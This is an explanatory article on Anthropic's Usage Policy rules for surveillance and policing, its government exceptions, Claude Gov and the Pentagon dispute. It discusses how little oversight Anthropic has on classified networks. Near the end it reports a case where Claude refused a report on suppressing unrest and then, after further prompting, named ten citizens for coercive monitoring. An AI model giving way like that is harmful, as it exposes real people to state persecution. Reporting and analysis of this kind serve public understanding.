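# Anthropic's Usage Policy and government, law enforcement and surveillance uses of Claude

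## What the Usage Policy forbids in surveillance and policing

Anthropic, an American AI company, publishes a Usage Policy that sets rules for what anyone may do with its Claude models. The policy forbids most surveillance and many uses by the police. Since 2024 Anthropic has agreed different terms with some US government agencies, but US officials still complained in 2025 about the limits on law enforcement. In 2026 the Department of Defense demanded terms that would allow it any lawful use of Claude, and the dispute went to court.

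Anthropic published the current version of the policy, the fifth, on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) dates the four earlier versions to 15 September 2023, 6 June 2024, 26 June 2024 and 15 September 2025.

### Whom the policy binds, and how Anthropic enforces it

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products. This includes people who chat with Claude in Anthropic's own apps, developers who connect their software to it, customers who get Claude from a cloud provider or a reseller, and end users of any product that includes Claude. A police department that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud is therefore under the same rules as one that signs up directly. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains this for customers of Amazon Bedrock and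 Google Cloud. The policy's 2025 version already covered resellers' customers, though it described them less fully.

The same goes for agents, models that act on their own through browsers and other tools. Whoever builds or runs an agent is responsible for what it does. Anthropic's earlier help article *Using agents according to our usage policy* gives examples of prohibited uses, including tracking people's online activities without notice or consent and compiling profiles of people from their sensitive characteristics.

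The policy binds users by contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for instance, make it part of the agreement that every individual user accepts. Anthropic's Safeguards Team runs detection and monitoring systems, and when it suspects a violation it may warn the user or slow down, limit, suspend or close the account. Rijo compared the texts and found that the suspicion threshold is new, since the 2025 version referred to cases where Anthropic had learned of a violation. Some safeguards also block outputs in real time, and Anthropic states that a block does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule.

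According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so about one appeal in ten succeeded. The total includes bans for any reason, such as breaches of the terms of service or use from unsupported regions, so it doesn't show how many involved surveillance or policing.

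### The clauses

The policy has fifteen sections of prohibitions that apply to all users and all uses. One section, with nine clauses, covers surveillance, censorship, law enforcement and criminal justice.

The first prohibition is on having Claude "make or suggest" decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice. Anthropic's examples include whether to investigate, charge, arrest, detain or prosecute somebody, what sentence to impose, and whether to grant or revoke early release. Because the rule covers suggestions, a detective who asks Claude whom to investigate breaks it even if they then make up their own mind.

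Anthropic is more lenient about other important decisions. An employer may use Claude to rank job applicants, and a public authority may use it to recommend who gets a benefit, provided that a qualified person reviews the recommendation and can change it, and that the individual is told AI played a part. Anthropic notes that law enforcement and criminal justice decisions fall outside this arrangement, so human review does not make them permissible. The distinction is slightly odd, because Anthropic permits using Claude to determine somebody's asylum status with human review, but not to suggest that the police detain the same person.

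The second clause is the broad one. It bars users from targeting or tracking a person, or the person's property, without consent. The forms of monitoring that count are wide: physical location, biometrics (bodily measurements such as those of a face), movements, online activities, communications and associations. It makes no difference whether the monitoring happens live or "through analysis of previously collected data". Anthropic names four uses that fall under the ban:

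- facial recognition
- battlefield management, meaning software that helps commanders keep track of forces and targets
- predictive policing, which forecasts from data where crimes will happen or who will commit them
- monitoring in law enforcement investigations

Only consent lifts this ban, which applies whether or not the surveillance is legal. The policy covers illegal conduct in a separate section at the top, and the tracking clause has no exception for conduct that the law permits. Anthropic also makes no exception for search warrants, which give the police authority to search but not the suspect's consent.

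The clause protects "a person", without distinguishing between citizens and foreigners or between people inside and outside a country. The same ban applies to an intelligence service that wants to follow a foreign official abroad and to a police force that wants to follow a local resident. The public rule is therefore much wider than "domestic surveillance", the subject of much of the later argument. Anthropic reserves the right to agree other terms with certain government customers, but an agency without such terms is bound by the same rule as everyone else.

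The third clause extends the ban to toolmakers. Users may not build or improve the surveillance capabilities of tools, systems or infrastructure "designed for" the uses that the section prohibits. A programmer can break this rule without giving Claude any data about real people.

Anthropic also forbids identifying the people behind anonymous accounts or compiling dossiers on individuals in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. This does not rule out helping a reporter find out who owns a shell company. A separate section on privacy bans collecting biometric data without permission.

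The Usage Policy forbids using Claude to score individuals on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent. It also forbids using Claude in biometric systems that infer people's race, politics, religion, union membership or sexual orientation from their bodies. Users may not infer people's emotions either, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban on identifying content to censor applies to work "on behalf of a government organization", so a private forum may use Claude to moderate its posts.

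The last clause is a catch-all, forbidding any law enforcement application that violates or impairs people's liberty, civil liberties or human rights. Read literally, it would cover a great deal, since every arrest impairs somebody's liberty. Anthropic presumably means something narrower, but the policy doesn't define these terms, and Anthropic decides how to apply them.

### What stays allowed

A short paragraph after the nine clauses lists what the section does not prohibit. Analysis or tracking that people have agreed to is allowed. Anthropic's examples are fraud detection and money laundering checks on a bank account, and consumer apps that the user has opted into.

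The paragraph also permits aggregated or anonymised analysis, content moderation, authorised security research, journalism, and legal research and analysis by law enforcement agencies or courts, as long as nobody uses any of these for purposes the section forbids.

The Usage Policy does not ban police forces as a group. Anthropic states that the policy does not categorically exclude any industry or line of business and that the company looks at how people use its products. None of the nine clauses forbids a police department from using Claude to plan shifts, draft a training manual or repair its payroll software.

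### How the wording changed

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in effect from 15 September of that year, forbade businesses "any law enforcement application" but listed exceptions for US agencies. These agencies could use Claude for back-office work such as call centres, accounting and summarising documents, for analysing data to find missing persons, and for "other applications" that did not impair anyone's liberty or rights. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in effect from 6 June, applied this rule to all users, added internal training to the back-office list and no longer limited the exceptions to US agencies.

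| Subject | September 2023 | June 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police use in general | Ban, with exceptions for US agencies | Ban, with exceptions for law enforcement organisations | No general ban; a list of forbidden uses |
| Criminal justice decisions | Parole and sentencing | Parole and sentencing, as examples | Every stage from investigation to release, and suggestions too |
| Tracking without consent | Location, behaviour, communication | Location, emotional state, communication | Adds biometrics, online activity, associations, property and stored data |
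| Finding missing persons | Express exception | Express exception | No mention |
| Scoring people's trustworthiness | Ban | Ban | Ban unless the person has notice or consents |

Anthropic removed the structure of a ban with exceptions in a rewrite that it announced on 15 August 2025 and put into effect on 15 September. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the exceptions had sometimes made it hard to tell which uses were permitted, and says that the new language "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". Anthropic still prohibited surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring, and still permitted the back-office and analytical uses it had allowed before.

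That may well describe how Anthropic applied the rule, but the current list of forbidden uses works differently from the 2024 text's general ban with exceptions. An unanticipated police use was forbidden under the 2024 text until Anthropic added it to the exceptions, whereas under the current text it is allowed unless a clause forbids it. For example, reconstructing a road accident from measurements of the scene is hardly back-office work, but it tracks nobody and need not suggest whom to charge.

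The current text also drops the exception for missing-person searches that the 2023 and 2024 texts contained. A missing person cannot consent to a search, and searching their phone location and messages is tracking in the plain sense of the second clause. A police force that wanted to rely on the old exception would have to cite the company's August 2025 assurance that nothing had changed.

Anthropic gave a similar but weaker assurance about the October 2026 revision, writing in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that "most of the updates" clarify existing rules. It added that the new examples draw partly on misuse for surveillance that it had seen over the past year. Cornelißen lists the wording on whom to investigate, arrest or charge among the changes, and describes the phrase on previously collected data as a new emphasis. He adds that once a rule is explicitly in the text, a customer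 or a legal department can hold a product team to it.

The phrase on stored data is probably the most important of these clarifications for police work, because much of an investigation involves going through material the police already hold. Under the 2024 wording, a detective could have argued that reading old records is not tracking, but that argument is now very hard to make.

### Six cases

The following cases are hypothetical. The verdicts are interpretations of the November 2026 text, not rulings by Anthropic, and assume the user has no special government terms.

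A prosecutor can ask Claude for precedents on whether a court will admit a certain kind of evidence, because the policy permits legal research by law enforcement agencies. The prosecutor cannot describe a particular defendant and ask whether the evidence is strong enough to charge. Claude would then be suggesting a decision to charge, and because of the proviso, calling the request legal analysis would not make it permissible.

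The policy just as clearly forbids a detective from uploading the case files on a series of burglaries and asking for a list of suspects to investigate first. The first clause names decisions to investigate, and a ranking of suspects is a suggestion about whom to investigate. The request is still forbidden if an experienced officer checks the list before anyone acts on it.

Anthropic gives a bank's screening of its customers' transactions for signs of money laundering as an example of analysis that people have agreed to, so a bank can clearly use Claude for this. But a person who sent money to the account may bank elsewhere and have agreed to nothing. The example's wording, screening "on a financial account", suggests that Anthropic accepts the account holder's agreement as enough, but it leaves unclear whether the bank may go on to build a profile of the sender.

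A police department may use Claude to chart burglaries by district and month from a city's published, anonymised crime statistics, because this is aggregated analysis. It is less clear whether the department may ask Claude which streets to patrol next week based on where burglaries are likely. Such forecasts are commonly called predictive policing, which Anthropic forbids by name. But the ban appears in a clause about tracking people and their property, and a forecast about a street doesn't track anyone in particular. The forecast is probably still a violation, because the clause names predictive policing.

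If the police seize a suspect's phone under a warrant and ask Claude to work out from the call records whom the suspect spoke to most often in the week before a robbery, the request looks forbidden. The records show communications and associations, the suspect has not consented, the data were previously collected and the purpose is a criminal investigation. It is unclear how little analysis is enough to fall under the ban. Putting a call log into a readable table seems some way short of tracking anybody, and the 2023 and 2024 texts expressly exempted document summaries. Consent can also be complicated, because a robbery victim may willingly hand over their own phone, but the people who called the victim have not consented.

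The contractor is the hardest of the six cases. A software company uses Claude to write a search tool for a police database of number plates, recorded by roadside cameras with the time and place. The contractor never asks Claude to look up a car, but a car is property, its past positions are previously collected data, and the owner has not consented. A tool that shows where a given car has been therefore serves a use that the section prohibits. If that is what the tool is for, the third clause forbids building it. Much depends on the words "designed for", however. A similar database might exist to bill drivers for a toll road, and the same search function would then help a clerk answer a complaint about an invoice. The clause also covers only "surveillance capabilities". Having Claude speed up plate searches would improve such a capability, while having it fix the product's login page arguably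 would not. The contractor could not be sure from the text alone whether the work is allowed.

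## Exceptions for government agencies and the Claude Gov models

Some government agencies do not have to follow all of Anthropic's public Usage Policy because Anthropic has agreed to different terms with them. In one sentence of the policy's introduction, Anthropic reserves the right to agree to special terms with "certain governmental customers", tailoring the limits on use to each customer's public role and legal authority. Such a contract term is a government exception.

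Anthropic can make an exception only if it judges that the contract's restrictions and any applicable safeguards are "adequate to mitigate the potential harms" that the Usage Policy addresses. The policy does not provide for an outside reviewer or for publishing Anthropic's judgment, and it does not specify which governments and agencies count as "certain". It also does not limit exceptions to national security or to the United States, so in principle Anthropic could make one for a city police force. The exceptions it has described in public all concern US national security.

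### The 2024 exceptions

Anthropic announced the first exceptions in June 2024. They allowed "carefully selected government agencies", which it didn't name, to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's three examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent or deter it.

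Every other restriction in the Usage Policy still applied, and Anthropic specifically named those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exception was for analysis, so an agency could use Claude to read intercepted messages but, on a plain reading, not to help intercept them. The intelligence also had to be foreign, so the 2024 exceptions did not cover a detective investigating a local trafficking ring, even though human trafficking is often a police matter.

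The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2. The levels come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks that sets capability thresholds, for example for helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger security and stricter deployment measures. Every Claude model on sale in June 2024 was at ASL-2, so the limit initially excluded none of them. It began to matter in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, a step mentioned in *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025).

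Anthropic does not seem to have announced what happened to the limit. The current clause on government customers doesn't contain it, and agencies now use much newer models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, refers to news reports that the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, then Anthropic's new model, around April 2026. The limit has very probably lapsed, although the terms on which the agency got the model are unclear from those reports.

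### How Claude reached the agencies

Anthropic first offered Claude to government agencies through Amazon's cloud. In June 2024, it made Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet available in Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies and in GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government customers.

In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with Amazon. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to US defence and intelligence agencies, built the Claude 3 and 3.5 models into that software. According to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, the models ran in an environment with Impact Level 6 accreditation, a Pentagon security grade for information up to "secret", one step below top secret. The companies expected officials to use Claude to process large amounts of data, find patterns, review documents and make decisions under time pressure.

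The district court found that the Pentagon has used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Anthropic announced the models publicly in June 2025. *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), a Nextgov/FCW article, cites a person familiar with the product as saying that the models can operate in top secret environments.

Anthropic made its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in July 2025, according to the company's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Anthropic described it as a two-year agreement to build prototypes, with a ceiling of $200 million, which the Pentagon had not promised to spend in full. Google, OpenAI and xAI got similar agreements. The Pentagon later cancelled Anthropic's agreement because of their dispute, AP reported in *Anthropic seeks to debunk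 Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026).

In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for a year, at a price of $1 according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*. Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* listed two products, Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, and described the second as suitable for sensitive unclassified work. Claude for Government is easy to confuse with Claude Gov, and even the district court called the August offer Claude Gov. But Anthropic restricts the Claude Gov models to people who work in classified environments, so a civilian agency clerk who used Claude under the $1 offer was presumably using an ordinary model on a government-approved cloud. The General Services Administration, which arranges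 purchases for federal agencies, ended the deal in February 2026 after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

An agency does not get an exception just by buying Claude. Anthropic requires federal customers who buy through the reseller Carahsoft to comply with the ordinary Usage Policy. They must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how they use the service.

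### How Claude Gov differs from ordinary Claude

Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* lists four improvements. The models refuse less when working with classified information, understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret complex cybersecurity data better. Anthropic built the models using feedback from its government customers and says they went through the same safety testing as all its other models.

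Only the first item on the list is about the model's willingness to help, and the announcement limits that item to classified material. In its complaint, Anthropic wrote more broadly that Claude Gov is also less likely to refuse requests about military operations or threat analysis.

The government exception is in what the complaint calls a "government-specific addendum" to the Usage Policy, which allows the analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence. Anthropic notes that civilian users may not do this. Claude Gov is not itself an exception, because training affects whether Claude answers a request, while the contract determines whether the customer may make it. The Claude Gov announcement does not mention any change to the rules.

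In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using an ordinary commercial model that refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had no objection to the CDC's work, and when it learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency. The district court saw nothing in the record suggesting that the CDC was unhappy with the solution.

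If an analyst asks Claude Gov for something that the contract forbids, the model may well refuse, but this isn't guaranteed, and Anthropic has trained this version to refuse less often. If the model answers, the analyst has still broken the contract.

### From one exception to two limits

By January 2026, the Pentagon's terms allowed much more than the 2024 exceptions had. According to the district court, they permitted offensive cyber operations and "certain intelligence collection" as well as foreign intelligence analysis. The companies whose platforms provided Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to these terms. The court also found that the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that select and attack targets without human oversight.

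By then, the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. The last column of the table shows roughly what the Pentagon could have done under the terms Anthropic offered.

| Use | Exceptions of June 2024 | Pentagon terms in January 2026 | Anthropic's offer in the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
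| Collecting intelligence | No exception | Allowed in part | Allowed if lawful, short of mass surveillance of Americans |
| Cyber operations | Ban on malicious operations | Offensive operations allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Weapons | Ban on design and use | Ban on lethal autonomous warfare; other terms unclear | Ban on lethal autonomous warfare only |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Ban | Ban | Ban |

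The change from allowing only analysis to also allowing some collection matters most for surveillance. Under the 2024 exceptions, the agency had to gather information by other means before Claude could read it. Once the terms allow some collection, Claude can help gather it. The court did not specify which kinds of collection the terms covered.

It is less certain that Anthropic reversed itself on cyber operations. The 2024 announcement kept the ban on "malicious" operations, and Anthropic might not regard a US military attack on an enemy's network as malicious. The change was public by the time of the lawsuit, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had listed cyber operations among the Pentagon's existing uses of Claude in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He also called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy,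 a position very different from the 2024 ban on designing or using weapons.

### Three kinds of surveillance

Accounts of the dispute often confuse broad limits with much narrower ones. In *Anthropic*, for instance, Constantin (2026) describes Amodei as ruling out "domestic surveillance" by the Pentagon, but the contract's limit was on mass surveillance.

The public rule is the widest. It forbids tracking anyone without consent, in any country, and tracking one person is enough to break it.

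Domestic surveillance by law enforcement is a narrower category, and the phrase comes from reporting on the 2025 dispute. A source told Gizmodo that agencies were using Claude for national security, including cybersecurity, but that the Usage Policy restricted uses related to domestic surveillance. The policy has no separate rule on domestic surveillance. An exception for foreign intelligence lifts part of the public ban but leaves in place the ban on tracking people within the country. That ban applies even when police have a judge's permission to follow a single suspect.

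The limit on mass domestic surveillance, which Anthropic insisted on in its talks with the Pentagon, is the narrowest. It applies only to surveillance that is both large-scale and domestic.

Suppose an agency has phone location records and wants Claude to work out where people went. If the phone belongs to a foreign official abroad, the public rule forbids the request, but an agency with the 2024 exceptions could make it as part of authorised foreign intelligence analysis. If the phone belongs to an American whom the police suspect of an ordinary robbery, the 2024 exceptions do not apply, because the analysis is not foreign intelligence. Anthropic's offer to the Pentagon would probably not have ruled out a similar lawful request from a military investigator, since tracking one person is not mass surveillance. If the records cover every phone in an American city, all of these limits forbid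 the request, and Anthropic refused to allow it even for the Pentagon.

It is also unclear whom the narrowest limit covers. Amodei wrote of "mass domestic surveillance", while the court's phrase was "mass surveillance of Americans" and the complaint at one point refers to "U.S. persons", a legal term that generally includes permanent residents. The choice of wording could determine whether the limit covers a foreign student in Chicago or an American living in Paris. In a statement on the supply chain risk designation, Anthropic objected to "mass domestic surveillance of Americans", which, read strictly, would exclude both. None of these documents states how many people an agency must monitor before the surveillance counts as mass.

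### Unpublished terms and foreigners

The public can read the Usage Policy's rules for ordinary users but cannot check what a selected agency may do under an exception. Someone who reads that Anthropic bans facial recognition, for example, cannot know whether a particular intelligence agency has an exception for it.

Anthropic wrote in its complaint that it does not impose the same restrictions on the military as on civilians, and that its contracts recognise the government's "unique needs and capabilities". This is a fair reason for having different rules, because much of an intelligence agency's work depends on studying foreigners without their consent. But it does not explain why the rules should be unpublished, and the 2024 announcement shows that Anthropic can describe an exception without revealing anything about an operation.

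Much of what is public about the later terms came out through lawsuits. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), by the journalist Sam Biddle, describes more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic and three competitors. Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. They include a contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks, but in September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the equivalent documents for the other companies. The government is therefore responsible for some of the secrecy. Anthropic could still publish its own standard addendum, unless the government objects, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

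The other objection concerns foreigners. The public rule protects "a person" regardless of nationality, yet Anthropic's first exception for selected agencies allowed them to analyse intelligence about people abroad. Neither of the limits it kept in 2026 restricts mass surveillance of a foreign population. The word "lawful" gives these people little protection either, since American law protects foreigners abroad from US surveillance far less than it protects Americans.

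Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence but considers mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He argues that the law has not caught up with AI. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model could automatically combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, on a massive scale.

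This is a good argument for the domestic limit. A government that can watch all of its own citizens can use what it learns, through its police and prosecutors, to hold on to power. It has less of this power over people in other countries. But the privacy half of the argument applies equally to Germans and Brazilians, because a model can assemble their records just as easily as Americans'. Amodei justifies Anthropic's military work as a defense of democracies against autocratic adversaries, but the published exception for foreign intelligence does not distinguish between adversaries and allies. Anthropic does not seem to have said directly why people in allied democracies should have less protection from surveillance with Claude than Americans have.

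### What Anthropic can see on classified networks

Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude. It cannot read the prompts, and the district court treated this as undisputed. Claude Gov has a monitoring system that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the system cannot block anything. On its commercial products, by contrast, Anthropic can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

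Anthropic also cannot change a model or shut it down after delivering it to the Pentagon or a contractor. In April 2026 it told a federal appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026), and the district court later accepted unrebutted evidence to the same effect. To replace a model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test without Anthropic's supervision before anyone uses it in operations.

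These facts helped Anthropic in court, because the Pentagon had accused it of being able to interfere with Claude during a military operation. They also mean the two limits are only promises by the customer. The court called the Pentagon's usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. If an analyst used Claude to build profiles of a million Americans, Anthropic could only learn of it from someone else, such as a contractor, an official or a reporter.

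Anthropic does get some information about how government agencies use Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said that one of the company's executives, while talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic must therefore have known or suspected that Claude had played a part. But a conversation with a vendor can't replace monitoring, and it is hard to see how Anthropic could detect a breach that everyone involved wanted to hide.

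The Usage Policy requires that the contract terms and the safeguards together be adequate. On a classified network, the main safeguard that Anthropic itself provides is the model's training, and Anthropic has trained Claude Gov to refuse less. When Anthropic judges the arrangement adequate, it is therefore relying largely on the agency to obey the contract and on the government's own oversight to catch violations.

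## Why officials objected in 2025, and Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's known exceptions to its Usage Policy are for agencies that work on national security. In 2025, contractors for federal law enforcement agencies asked to use Claude in ways the policy forbids, and Anthropic refused. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025), a Semafor article, made the refusals public on 17 September.

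### What Semafor reported

The contractors wanted to use Claude for several tasks, including surveillance of US citizens, and Anthropic refused to make an exception for them. Albergotti reports that the policy limited use of Claude by the FBI, the Secret Service, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) because these agencies conduct surveillance. He does not say what the contractors planned to build, how many of them asked, or whether they meant to work under warrants.

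The officials told Albergotti that in some cases the Claude models on Amazon's government cloud were the only leading models cleared for top secret work. In those cases, a contractor could not easily take a refused task to another supplier.

Albergotti's account relies on two unnamed senior officials, both critical of Anthropic, and the company declined to comment. The refusals are easy to believe because they are what one would expect from the published policy. The officials' suspicions about Anthropic's motives are much less certain.

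### The objections

The officials worried that Anthropic was enforcing its policy selectively, based on politics. The company had already clashed with the administration by opposing a proposed law that would have stopped US states from regulating AI.

But Anthropic already had its general ban on law enforcement use in June 2024, more than seven months before Trump took office, so the ban would also have applied to a contractor for Biden's FBI. Anthropic also gave Trump's Pentagon looser terms than any it announced under Biden, which is hard to explain as partisanship.

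The officials' charge is that Anthropic enforces the rule selectively, so the rule's age doesn't refute it. To support the charge, they would have needed an example of a similar request that Anthropic had approved for a customer it liked better, and Albergotti reports none. Anthropic can't easily disprove the charge either, because it grants exceptions at its own discretion and has published few of the terms.

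The officials also called the terms vague, and Albergotti adds that the policy did not define "domestic surveillance". This criticism was only partly fair, because the 2024 text already listed facial recognition and predictive policing among the forbidden uses, and Anthropic's clearer rewrite took effect two days before the article appeared. The current version is more specific still, but no more permissive.

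Vagueness is a bigger problem for the narrower limit that Anthropic later defended against the Pentagon. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supports Anthropic's lawsuit but points out that "mass surveillance" is not a term of art in American surveillance law. If the Pentagon films everyone who walks up to its door and compares their faces with those of known terrorists, that is mass surveillance in the ordinary sense, and it is legal. Wittes would limit the term to the covert collection of bulk data on Americans without a warrant or other legal process, and would exclude analysis of data the government already holds. His definition is clearer, but it would permit much of what worries Anthropic, which is a model sifting through records an agency has already bought.

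One of the officials complained that Anthropic was making a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. It plainly was, and the best reply is Wittes's argument that a company may decide which uses to sell its product for, and that a government that dislikes the limits can use a different product. His argument is less convincing if Claude was the only model cleared for some work, though the agencies could still investigate by other means, and OpenAI has since signed a contract for classified networks. The complaint is stronger when a judge has approved the surveillance, because Anthropic is then overriding the judge's view of what is justified as well as the agency's.

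The last objection is Albergotti's own. He argues that traditional software comes without such limits, so an agency with Microsoft Office needn't worry whether it uses Excel to track weapons or pencils. He adds that suppliers who "pick and choose" how customers use their software are generally frowned on in government contracting.

Eight days later, Microsoft itself provided a counterexample. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), its president told employees that the company had disabled a set of services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense, and wrote that "like every company, we decide what products and services to offer". The Guardian had reported allegations that the Israeli military used Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) had responded that its standard terms prohibit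 such use.

Albergotti's comparison to Excel on an office computer is a poor fit for most uses of Claude, because Claude on a commercial cloud is a service that the supplier provides every day and can stop providing. The comparison fits better on the Pentagon's classified networks, where Anthropic can neither read the prompts nor switch the model off. Even where a supplier can cut off a customer, doing so may achieve little. Lawfare cites Israeli press reports in which military officials said the unit had backed up its data before it lost access.

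### How OpenAI's rules compare

Albergotti contrasted Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's, which at the time prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals". He took this to mean that OpenAI accepted legal monitoring by the police.

OpenAI has since replaced that wording. According to ConductAtlas's summary, the October 2025 version required OpenAI's approval for any national security or intelligence purpose. *Usage policies* (2025) also prohibited automating high-stakes law enforcement decisions without human review. The current version, *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November and extends the approval requirement to law enforcement.

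OpenAI's default for police work is therefore stricter than it was when Albergotti praised its carve-outs, but police can do much more with approval. OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships do not rule out investigations as a category. OpenAI writes that governments should make the hard trade-offs over force and privacy, as long as they are accountable to the public and respect the rule of law. The table compares what a US police force may do under each company's published rules.

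| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Police work in general | Allowed unless a clause forbids it | Needs approval |
| Tracking one suspect under a warrant | Forbidden without a government exception | Possible with approval |
| Suggesting whom to arrest | Forbidden, even if an officer decides | Possible with approval, if an officer really decides |
| Predicting who will commit a crime | Forbidden | Forbidden if based only on personal traits or profiling |
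| Mass domestic surveillance | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The two companies look closest on mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI's definition covers everyone within a government's jurisdiction, so it would protect a foreign student in Chicago, whom some of Anthropic's wording may leave out. But OpenAI's definition covers collecting and analysing data only when this is "unauthorized or unconstrained", which leaves a gap. An agency that bought location records under its own internal rules could argue that its analysis was both authorised and constrained. It is unclear whether OpenAI would accept that argument.

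### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's fullest public argument on domestic surveillance is in a statement Amodei published on 26 February 2026, five months after the Semafor article. He wrote it for the dispute with the Pentagon, and it deals with mass surveillance, not ordinary policing. He argued that the government can lawfully buy scattered records about people, that AI can join them into a full picture of anyone's life, and that the law permits this only because it is out of date. If he is right, a limit that only repeats the law would not protect people from this.

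Considerable evidence shows that the government buys such records. Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, collected much of it in a brief supporting Anthropic, filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, acknowledged that it had been buying location data from US smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search the data. Another supplier sold the military location data from ordinary phone apps, including a weather app and a popular Muslim prayer app. Outside the military, the FBI buys data from commercial brokers and ICE has bought smartphone locations in bulk, and Semafor named both agencies.

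It is less certain that all these purchases are lawful. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to have a warrant, court order or subpoena when they demand certain data from communications providers, but it does not cover data brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police need a warrant to obtain seven days of a person's past phone locations. The ACLU and CDT consider the decision relevant to bought data, while the Defense Intelligence Agency considers it too narrow to apply. For his first step, Amodei could more carefully say that no statute clearly forbids the purchases and that the agencies treat them as legal. That is enough for his argument, because under a contract for any lawful use, the agency's own lawyers largely decide what is lawful.

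The claim about AI is harder to test. The ACLU and CDT give the example of a purchased dataset that shows the movements of thousands of phones without their owners' names. AI can match names to phones faster than people can, then add browsing records and social media posts. The groups also mention a US border agency that uses a predictive program to flag drivers with "suspicious" travel patterns. These examples make the claim plausible, but most involve specialised tools, and none shows a general-purpose model compiling profiles of a whole population.

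### How governments have used Claude for surveillance

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, provides more direct evidence. It describes surveillance operations that the company found and disrupted between January and July 2026, most of them run by or for governments.

In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and can generate a dossier on any phone number. Claude wrote software but did not analyse the intercepted data. The Usage Policy's clause on toolmakers now forbids this kind of work.

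A Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious groups once had many teams of analysts but is now one office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In another Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which included coercive questioning and close monitoring.

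Anthropic also banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units associated with Iranian security agencies. One unit was part of an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. This unit used Claude in an analysis of 155,216 tweets that identified 39 opposition accounts to monitor. The other unit built a browser extension that harvested people's identities from social networks and was disguised as a tool for looking up prayer times.

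These cases are good evidence that AI removes a practical limit on surveillance, the number of people a government must employ to do it, but weaker evidence that AI can already produce a full picture of everyone. Only the Malian platform covered a whole population, and the Iranian figure comes to about 17 people a day. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but had not fundamentally changed whom governments target.

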